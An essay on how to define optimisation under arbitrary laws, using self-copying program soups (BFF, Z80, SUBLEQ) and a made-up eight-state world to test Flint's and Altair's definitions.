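The short runs test whether self-copying programs were present by chance at the start. A single self-copying program takes over a soup within 128 epochs about a fifth of the time, so if many soups had started with one, there would have been far more than three takeovers. The runs without mutation show that self-copying programs can also arise without random changes to the bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that they arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

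Both kinds of definition apply fairly easily to this world. Suppose we count a takeover when the score reaches 1 bit per byte, a threshold used in one of the paper's analyses. A typical random soup needs 8 bits per byte to describe, while a soup that passes needs at most 7. The soup has about 8.4 million bytes, and descriptions that short are so rare that fewer than about one in 2^8,400,000 random soups could pass. If all soups are equally likely in the reference distribution, a soup after a takeover has at least about 8.4 million bits of absolute optimisation.

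A soup filled by hand with copies of an inert string would score just as high. Once the programs ran, though, mutations would gradually spoil the inert copies, whereas a self-copying program can write over damaged ones. A soup taken over by self-copying programs therefore tends to stay in a small set of states despite perturbations, as Flint's definition requires. Whether random soups *tend* to reach those states is less clear, since 60 per cent haven't done so after 16,000 epochs. One could define the basin by probability, but the definition doesn't set a minimum.

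### The same experiment with other instructions

The share of soups with a takeover depends heavily on the language. In one version of the programming language Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and almost all runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also simulated the Z80, a real microprocessor, with 16-byte programs on a grid. The first self-copying programs used the processor's stack, a part of memory for temporary values, to write into their neighbours. More robust programs, which used an instruction that copies whole stretches of memory, usually replaced them later.

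No self-copying programs arose in SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. SUBLEQ can compute anything that the other languages can. The shortest self-copying program the team managed to write in it took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but the soup was still almost completely random after billions of executions. When they put a self-copying program into either soup by hand, its copies often took over quickly.

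So SUBLEQ permits self-copying programs and lets them spread, but they hardly ever appear by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the length of the shortest one is critical, though probably not the only factor. Their experiments with Forth support the view that other factors matter. When all the code was on one long tape instead of in separate programs, two adapted versions of their Forth instructions produced no self-copying programs, although a hand-written one again took over. Self-copying programs arose only after they changed the instructions. The relevant law therefore includes how programs meet as well as the language they are written in.

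### What later experiments changed

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, have since revised the explanation in *BFF*. They built a detector that tests whether an individual program copies itself, so they didn't have to wait for its copies to take over. This separates the first appearance of a self-copying program from its spread. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding one that copied itself.

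| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copying one |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, with bytes as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

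Running the soup is about six times as fast as drawing bytes uniformly, but drawing them from some well-chosen distributions is much faster. The last row is about 53 times as fast as the soup by this count (the paper prints 25, but that figure apparently uses the number of pairings). Gradual mutation can also beat the soup if the new bytes come from the best of these distributions.

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to search. That seems right, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because people chose the faster distributions knowing which bytes are instructions, and added 64 because it is the distance between matching positions in the two programs. When all new bytes are equally likely, mutation at rates like the soup's needs 40 to 90 times as many programs as the soup does. Interaction therefore finds self-copying programs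 faster than uninformed mutation, but much more slowly than a search that uses a little knowledge of the language.

They also tested whether self-copying programs build up from smaller pieces, by cancelling any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set limit. Self-copying programs still appeared, somewhat more slowly when the limit was strictest, but they no longer took over. The 2024 claim therefore needs to be split into one about how the first self-copying program appears and one about how its copies spread. Mutation alone can produce the first self-copying program, but its copies can spread only if programs interact. The spread matters more for Flint's definition, because one self-copying program among 131,072 hardly changes the state of the soup.

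In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task by dividing 2^19 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes into 32 groups and giving each group a polynomial to compute. A program that computes its polynomial correctly always gets to interact, unless the experimenters also penalise it for using many steps. A program that fails gets to interact three times in ten. Solving the task doesn't copy a program, so a program that solves it can spread only if it can also copy itself.

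The first self-copying programs to spread used nearly all of their 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for anything else. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, so the soup got worse by the experimenters' chosen ordering while self-copying programs were doing very well. Later programs copied themselves with a few bytes, using the Z80's instruction for copying a stretch of memory, and the number of solved tasks recovered and grew. Changing the law also changed the outcome. When Cicala and colleagues removed the memory-copying instruction and its close relatives, programs that copied one byte at a time in a loop took over instead, but much more slowly. Without the tasks, this takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

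### What the choice of worlds leaves open

These experiments answer two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the concept of optimisation makes sense under laws unlike ours, and a single clear case is enough to show that it does. The eater moves the whole board from many states to one in a world without energy, and both Flint's definition and the formula for absolute optimisation cover the eater and the soup without rewording. It doesn't matter here that people designed the eater or that Conway invented its world.

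How readily self-copying and selection arise plainly varies with the law, but people chose the laws. In BFF, they replaced the original language's input and output with instructions for copying bytes, which makes self-copying much easier. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the soup runs on a fixed interpreter, which carries out each instruction. A self-copying program therefore doesn't have to build anything that reads or runs it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this with self-copying patterns in some grid worlds, where the rule for each cell is simple and the pattern has to contain its own construction machinery. A few bytes that copy themselves in BFF are therefore a much smaller achievement than a pattern that copies itself on such a grid.

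The detectors also involve choices. Knierim and colleagues count a program as self-copying if at least 48 of its 64 bytes pass their test, though they report that any threshold from about 20 upwards gives similar results. The compression score can miss a self-copying program that dies out early, so the team built a direct test. No self-copying programs appeared in the SUBLEQ runs people had time for, but this doesn't prove that none can.

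The 40 per cent figure therefore applies only to one language, one soup size and one time limit. We can't infer from it what share of possible laws would produce selection, because BFF, Forth, the Z80 and SUBLEQ are not a random sample of them. To estimate that share, someone would have to decide how probable each instruction set should be, sample instruction sets accordingly, and count how many produce selection.

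## One eight-state world under five different laws

BFF, the Z80 and the Game of Life differ in their states as well as their laws, so comparing them can't show what the law alone contributes. To show that, we can take a much smaller world, with eight states numbered 0 to 7, and change only its law. Altair's *Draft* introducing optimisation works out the bits for eight equally likely states in a row, but doesn't give them a law. The five laws below are made up for this comparison, and their scores come from Altair's formulas.

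Higher-numbered states rank higher, and the reference distribution makes all eight states equally likely. State x then has 3 − log2(8 − x) bits of absolute optimisation. From state 0 to state 7, the scores are 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3, and their average is about 1.09.

| Law | Where state x goes next | Average relative optimisation after seven steps | Does it meet Flint's definition? |
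|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | x | 0 | No |
| Climb | x + 1, but 7 stays at 7 | About 1.91 bits | Yes |
| Cycle | x + 1, but 7 goes to 0 | 0 | No |
| Random | Any of the eight, with equal chances | 0 in expectation | No |
| Jump | 7 | About 1.91 bits | Yes |

The averages are over all eight starting states. Under Climb and Jump, the world reaches 7 by the seventh step from every starting state, so the average score rises from 1.09 bits to 3. Under Cycle, a world that starts at 0 gains 3 bits in seven steps, but worlds that start in the other seven states each end one place lower and lose 3 bits in total. Under Random, a world that starts at 0 gains 1.09 bits in expectation and one that starts at 7 loses 1.91, and the gains and losses cancel over all eight starting states.

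Climb and Jump meet Flint's definition because all eight starting states lead to a single target state. Cycle does not meet it, even though *The ground of optimization* allows the target to be a loop of several states, which dynamical systems theory calls a limit cycle. (Flint's example is a satellite in orbit, although he also says that a satellite isn't an optimising system.) Cycle's loop contains all eight states, so there are no states outside it that could lead into it. Cycle would pass Krakovna and Kumar's basic test, which counts a single visit to the target, if the target were 7. Random would pass too, since it is certain to reach 7 eventually.

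A single history wouldn't have been enough to fill in the table. From state 0, Climb and Cycle both produce 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and gain 3 bits. They differ only if the history continues to an eighth step or starts from another state.

The number of steps matters too. After one step, Jump has gained all of its 1.91 bits, while Climb has gained 0.375 on average. Altair's *Draft* on the optimisation toolbox reserves the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, which captures this difference. He also suggests plotting a trajectory's bits over time, and says that an accelerating curve is extremely common. Climb's curve from state 0 accelerates, with the first step gaining 0.19 bits and the last gaining 1, although the law does the same thing at each step. The acceleration here comes from the logarithm, so an accelerating curve needn't mean that a system is getting better at anything.

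In the same draft, Altair defines *counterfactual optimisation* as the gain of a single trajectory minus the average gain over all starting states. Under Climb, a world that starts at 0 scores 3 − 1.91, or 1.09 bits, and one that stays at 7 scores −1.91. Averaged over all the starts, these scores come to zero under every law, so the measure can pick out unusual trajectories within a world but can't compare one law with another. Altair accepts this in a later comment, where he says that if most trajectories rise as much as the one we are watching, it rightly won't register as an optimiser. That is sensible when we are looking for an agent in a world, but to find out whether the world as a whole converges, we need the average that the measure subtracts.

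### When can a step count as an improvement?

Under any law except Stay, some ordering makes some step an improvement, because at least one state x can be followed by a different state y. If y ranks at the top and all the other states tie, the step from x to y is an improvement worth 3 bits in the eight-state world. Under Stay, every state is followed by itself, and no ordering ranks a state above itself, so no step is an improvement. Absolute optimisation still ranks the states, and a world that rests at 7 has 3 bits throughout.

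This distinguishes a world with no change from every other world, but it shows only that we can find an ordering. Under Cycle and Random, other steps make the state worse in that same ordering. A stricter test requires an ordering in which no step makes the state worse and at least one makes it better. States on the same loop must then tie, because a rise on one part of the loop would require a fall on another. Every state is on a loop under Stay and Cycle, so neither law allows such an ordering. Random doesn't either, since any state can follow any other and all eight must tie. Climb and Jump both allow one, such as the order of the numbers.

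A deterministic law on finitely many states allows such an ordering exactly when it merges at least two states. A law that merges none is reversible, so every state is on a loop. If the law merges some, there are fewer destinations than states, so at least one state has no predecessor and can never recur. We can then rank states by how few steps they need to reach a loop, with all the states on loops tied at the top. Every step from a state outside a loop moves up this ranking, and no step moves down. This gives the same verdicts as the last column of the table without requiring a choice of target.

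The eight-state world has 8^8, or about 16.8 million, deterministic laws. Only 40,320 of them, about one in 416, are reversible, so a law picked at random would almost certainly merge some states. On average, only about 3.2 of the eight states would be on loops, and one law in eight would take every starting state to a single resting state. We should therefore expect convergence from a law we know nothing about. Convergence is remarkable in our universe because the known laws preserve volume.

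Some of these laws barely converge. A law that moves 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone takes eight states to seven, which is 0.19 bits when measured by the ratio of basin to target. One of Flint's commenters asked whether a target with one state fewer than the basin would count. Flint requires the target to be small but doesn't give a threshold, and it is hard to see where one could come from, so a number of bits is more useful here than a yes or no.

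### The law as an input

The best reason to think that one definition can serve every law is that we have just applied the same formula and definition to five laws without rewording either. Dynamical systems theory generally works this way too, since its definitions of a basin and an attractor refer to "the law" without saying which. Under Random, the next state isn't a function of the present one, so we need to extend the definition slightly by reading "tends to" as a statement about probabilities.

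Flint insists on studying physical systems so that we don't leave out whatever does the optimising. In the eight-state world, we stipulate that nothing outside the state affects what happens next, so nothing is left out. If the eight states were the contents of a register in a computer, we would have left out the computer, and his warning would apply. He therefore needs a law that covers everything relevant, but it doesn't have to be the law of our universe.

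A definition that can be applied under any law counts a great many systems as optimisers. The reviewer of Flint's post complains that it makes bacteria optimisers for infection, and a bubble of collapsing vacuum an optimiser for its own expansion. A commenter on Altair's introduction suspects that a solar flare would qualify. Altair accepts this, as he accepts the ball in the valley, and treats agents as a narrower class. The reviewer would prefer to start from agents. The dispute is over which concept is more useful, and both concepts take a law as an input.

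### What else we have to supply

A more serious objection is that the law is only one of several inputs, so two people who agree about a world's law can still disagree about whether it optimises. If we reverse the ordering so that lower numbers rank higher, Climb and Jump take every start to the worst state, and their average becomes −1.09 bits. Flint's verdict doesn't change, because his definition depends on where the states go, not on whether that is an improvement. Altair deliberately leaves the ordering open because, for any criterion, we can imagine a process that aims at it, and he thinks it would be unfair to rule some criteria out by definition.

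Even the zero for Stay depends on the reference distribution, which Altair allows to change with time because what we expect of a system may change. Suppose a world rests at 7. If we first consider all eight states equally likely, it scores 3 bits. If our reference distribution later includes only 6 and 7, in equal shares, the same state scores 1 bit. The difference is −2 bits, although nothing happened in the world. Altair notes that his result about doing nothing assumes the same distribution at both times. The distribution has to stay fixed if we want to measure change in the world and not change in our expectations.

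We also need probabilities to say that a target is "smaller" than its basin. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes that counting fails for infinite sets. A program that finds square roots may take every positive number to a narrow interval around the answer, but that interval contains as many real numbers as the whole positive line. The post also argues that a move from a large but improbable basin to a small but probable target isn't optimisation, because it was likely to happen anyway. Flint places the target inside the basin, so the target can't be more probable than the basin. But if state 7 has a reference probability of 0.9, reaching it from anywhere counts as only 0.15 bits of optimisation by the ratio of probabilities, against 3 bits if we count states. No distribution makes every point on an infinite line equally likely, so someone has to choose which distribution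 to use.

Whether a world counts as an optimising system also depends on which perturbations we permit. Suppose a bystander in Climb moves the state back to 0 whenever it would otherwise stay at 7. The world then runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, then 0 again, exactly as it does under Cycle. It is an optimising system that someone keeps disturbing if we treat the bystander as a perturbation, but not if we treat the bystander as part of the law. No record of the states would show which description is right. We would have to stop the bystander, or at least know whether anyone could.

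Real cases have the same ambiguity. A commenter on Flint's post notes that a satellite with no rockets slowly loses height and ends up as wreckage on the ground, so it does tend towards a target. Rockets that hold it in orbit are then a perturbation. If we choose the orbit as the target instead, the rockets belong to the optimising system and air resistance becomes the perturbation. The commenter similarly suggests treating friction on the billiard table as a perturbation to a system that tends towards full pockets, because without friction the balls would keep bouncing until nearly all of them had fallen in. That seems strained, because friction acts on a real table all the time. A perturbation that never stops is better counted as part of the law, but this is a rule of good modelling and Flint's definition doesn't require it.

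### Adding variables that reset to zero

Another commenter showed how easily we can inflate a basin by describing the system differently. If we add enough dummy variables to any world, and the law resets them all to zero at every step, the basin becomes enormous while the target stays the same size.

Stay shows how damaging this is. If we add ten binary dummy variables, the eight states become 8,192. After one step, all the dummies are 0 and only eight states remain. The basin is 1,024 times the size of the target, so the system appears to have gained 10 bits of optimisation, or 1,000 bits with a thousand dummies, even though nothing happened in the original world.

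We could answer that the enlarged world is no longer Stay. If the dummies are real features that could have had other values, the law clears ten bits at every step, and Flint's definition correctly reflects that. If they aren't real, the world could never be in 8,184 of the states, and we shouldn't count them. This answer works well for a register, because we can check what someone could write into it, but less well for a whole universe. Nobody outside a universe can put it into another state, so the claim that it *could* have been in one needs some other support.

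The commenter suggests using Occam's razor to choose the simplest state space that describes the system. This would remove the dummies, since they explain nothing. But simplicity depends on the language of the description, so the result would still depend on prior assumptions. The commenter hopes for a guarantee like the one for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Two observers might similarly agree about optimisation to within a constant factor, though the commenter suspects no such guarantee is possible.

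Altair's formula avoids the problem more simply. If we rank the 8,192 states only by their original number, so that states that differ only in their dummies tie, the share of states at or above each rank doesn't change, so the averages remain 0 bits for Stay and 1.91 for Climb. The dummies add bits only if we decide that a reset dummy is better than one that isn't, and those bits then reflect a preference we chose to include. Dummy variables are therefore much less of a problem for an ordering with a reference distribution than for the ratio of basin to target.

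They can still distort the score if we add them unevenly, because the result of assigning equal probabilities depends on how we list the states. Suppose state 7 comes in 1,024 versions and every other state in one. If all 1,031 are equally likely, state 7 has a probability of over 99 per cent, and its score falls from 3 bits to about 0.01.

The commenter's more realistic example is a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. By the ratio, it gains 8 bits if the variable has 8 bits and 64 if the variable has 64, although the task is no harder. One remedy might be to count how many other systems would have the same target. In the eight-state world, 262,144 deterministic laws, or one in 64, take every start to 7. But just as many take every start to 3, so the count gives no reason to think that 7 is a harder target. Counting would help only if we also weighted the laws, for instance by how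 short their descriptions are, and that again depends on the choice of a language.

### Declaring the result to be the target

The result above raises a familiar objection. If some ordering makes almost any step an improvement, we can rank whatever state a system ended in at the top and claim that the system was optimising for that state. The problem is worse in a continuous world, because a single state usually has probability zero and would score infinitely many bits.

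In his *Draft* on detecting optimisation, Altair replies with an analogy from probability. A fair coin has a one in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of producing any particular sequence of 20 tosses. Yet 20 heads in a row convince us that the coin isn't fair, while an irregular sequence doesn't. He explains the difference by the other hypotheses we have in mind. If one coin in 10,000 always lands heads, 20 heads make such a coin about 100 times as likely as a fair one. We could also imagine a coin rigged to produce the irregular sequence, which would make that result certain. But there are 2^20 possible sequences, and if we divide the prior probability of rigging equally among them, a coin rigged for any one sequence gets only 1/2^20 of it. This exactly cancels the advantage of making the result certain, so the irregular sequence gives us no reason to suspect rigging.

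The same is true of declared targets. If we see a world end in state 3, that outcome is eight times as likely if something was steering the world to 3 as it is by chance. But we could have named any of the eight states, so the prior probability of steering to 3 should be an eighth of the prior for steering in general. These two factors cancel, so the outcome is not evidence for or against steering.

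Altair gives targets with short descriptions more than an equal share, as Yudkowsky did for his 30 coin tosses. He measures length by Kolmogorov complexity and gives short programs higher prior probabilities, so a final state with a short description counts as evidence that something other than chance produced it. He adds that an optimiser that stores its own criterion is only part of the world. The criterion therefore has to be much shorter than a full description of a state, so we should expect real targets to be compressible.

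This is a good answer to the objection, but it can't help in a world as small as ours, because the fixed amount by which languages differ is larger than any difference between describing 3 and describing 7. It also detects pattern, which needn't come from optimisation. For example, a Stay world that begins with every variable at 0 always has a very short description. A commenter asked Altair whether he was equating optimisation with being non-random, and what he meant by compressible. He answered the second question, saying he meant lossless compression, measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

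Sometimes the short description appears only when we look at more of the world. Suppose someone sets 20 coins to match an irregular list of heads and tails on a sheet of paper. The coins alone look random, but the coins and the sheet together have a much shorter description than their length suggests, because the coins copy the list. So the test needs the whole state, including wherever the target is written down, which fits Altair's point about stored criteria.

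He also mentions two other tests. We can check whether a process still reaches the same result in other surroundings, and we can look inside it for a stored criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to them. The first test is closely related to the averages in the table, which already limit how much anyone can achieve by declaring a target. Under Stay, Cycle and Random, the average over all starts is zero for every ordering, because the eight states remain equally likely. Choosing the ranking afterwards can make Cycle look like an optimiser only if we show just one of its histories. Under Climb, the most flattering ranking puts 7 at the top and lets the rest tie, which gives about 2.63 bits. This ranking exaggerates the convergence, but the convergence is real. The objection is therefore weak against a definition that considers all trajectories, though it is strong against one that judges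 single trajectories.

We still need an ordering that we chose beforehand if we want to say that a system isn't optimising for anything worthwhile. A law that takes every state to 3 converges just as well as Jump, and it counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition even if we see no point in reaching 3.

### What different kinds of mathematics provide

The eight-state world is also misleadingly easy, because it has finitely many states and "reaching 7" can only mean arriving there. Altair's *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* surveys the mathematical settings in which people study change over time, each of which adds something different to a bare set of states.

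| Setting | What it adds | What it lets a definition express |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic processes | Probabilities for the next state | Gains in expectation, as under Random |
| Measure-preserving dynamics | A measure of sets of states, which the law leaves unchanged | Bits, and how thoroughly the law mixes the states |
| Topological dynamics | A notion of which states are near one another, and a continuous law | Attractors that states approach without arriving |
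| Computability | A tape of symbols and a finite list of rules | What a program can compute |

*Topology* is the branch of mathematics that makes nearness precise, with or without distances. Altair says that anyone who defines optimisation by attractors has to use it. We can see why by replacing the eight states with all the numbers from 0 to 1, again with higher numbers better and all equally likely, and having the law halve the distance to 1 at each step. From 0, the world goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. It never reaches 1, but with the usual notion of distance it approaches 1 from every starting point, so 1 is an attractor. If we kept the same states and law but treated every number as isolated from the others, so that only exact arrival counted as getting near, 1 would attract only itself.

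Counting bits requires a measure but not a notion of nearness. A state x scores −log2(1 − x), so halving the distance to 1 adds exactly one bit. Every start below 1 therefore gains 7 bits in seven steps and keeps gaining forever. A different reference distribution would change these numbers but not the attractor. If the law sent a state straight to 1, the gain would be infinite. In the comments on his introduction, Altair accepts an infinite score at the top of such a scale, because hitting one exact number by chance would be infinitely surprising.

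Infinite worlds also allow a law to merge states without converging, which is impossible with eight states. One of Altair's standard examples is the law that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. It merges states, since 0.1 and 0.6 both go to 0.2. But it only mixes the numbers, because it stretches the line to twice its length and lays the second half exactly over the first. Numbers that were evenly spread stay evenly spread, and the average gain is zero for any ordering, as it is under Cycle.

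Even the difference between a random law and a deterministic one depends on the setting. Altair remarks that stochastic processes and measure-preserving systems are essentially the same thing seen from different perspectives, and that we can convert one into the other. Strictly, this requires a process whose probabilities don't change over time. For Random, we can let the state be an endless list of numbers from 0 to 7, with the current one first, and let the law delete the first number at each step. This law is deterministic, and the only uncertainty is about which list the world started with.

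As usually defined, none of the four settings allows anything outside the system to act on it. Altair says they need modifying before an agent can act on them, and they also need modifying to include Flint's perturbations. We can treat a perturbation as a new starting state, but none of these theories specifies which perturbations to consider.

Altair says that finding a single theory to cover all these settings is "not a priority", although he isn't avoiding one either. He regards theorems as tools that apply as far as a situation fits their assumptions, and different situations will fit different assumptions. He also finds that the boundaries between settings blur in practice. In a book on ergodic theory, for example, most of the definitions needed only a measure, but many of the important theorems also needed a topology. His attitude seems reasonable for optimisation as well, because "states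 tend towards a smaller set" can be the same idea everywhere, even if "towards" and "smaller" need different mathematics in different settings.

A commenter on the survey does want the single theory, but admits that wanting one is a warning sign of a crackpot as well as a way to find new paradigms. The commenter is interested in systems that funnel reality towards a subset of the possible outcomes, and had assumed that such systems need time. But the commenter suggests that influence or causality may be what matters, and that time may be just one structure that causes can have.

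The eight-state world gives this some support. We can describe Jump without a clock, as a device whose output is 7 whatever its input. Seven steps of Climb are a chain of seven devices, each of which adds 1 to its input, or leaves it alone if it is already 7, and passes the result to the next. If we replace "earlier" and "later" with "cause" and "effect" throughout the table, every entry stays the same. But influence alone doesn't identify the laws that funnel. Under Stay and Cycle, the input completely determines the output, and nothing funnels. The input makes no difference under Random or Jump, but of those two only Jump funnels, because its output is always the same. To see that, we still need the rule for what each input would have led to.
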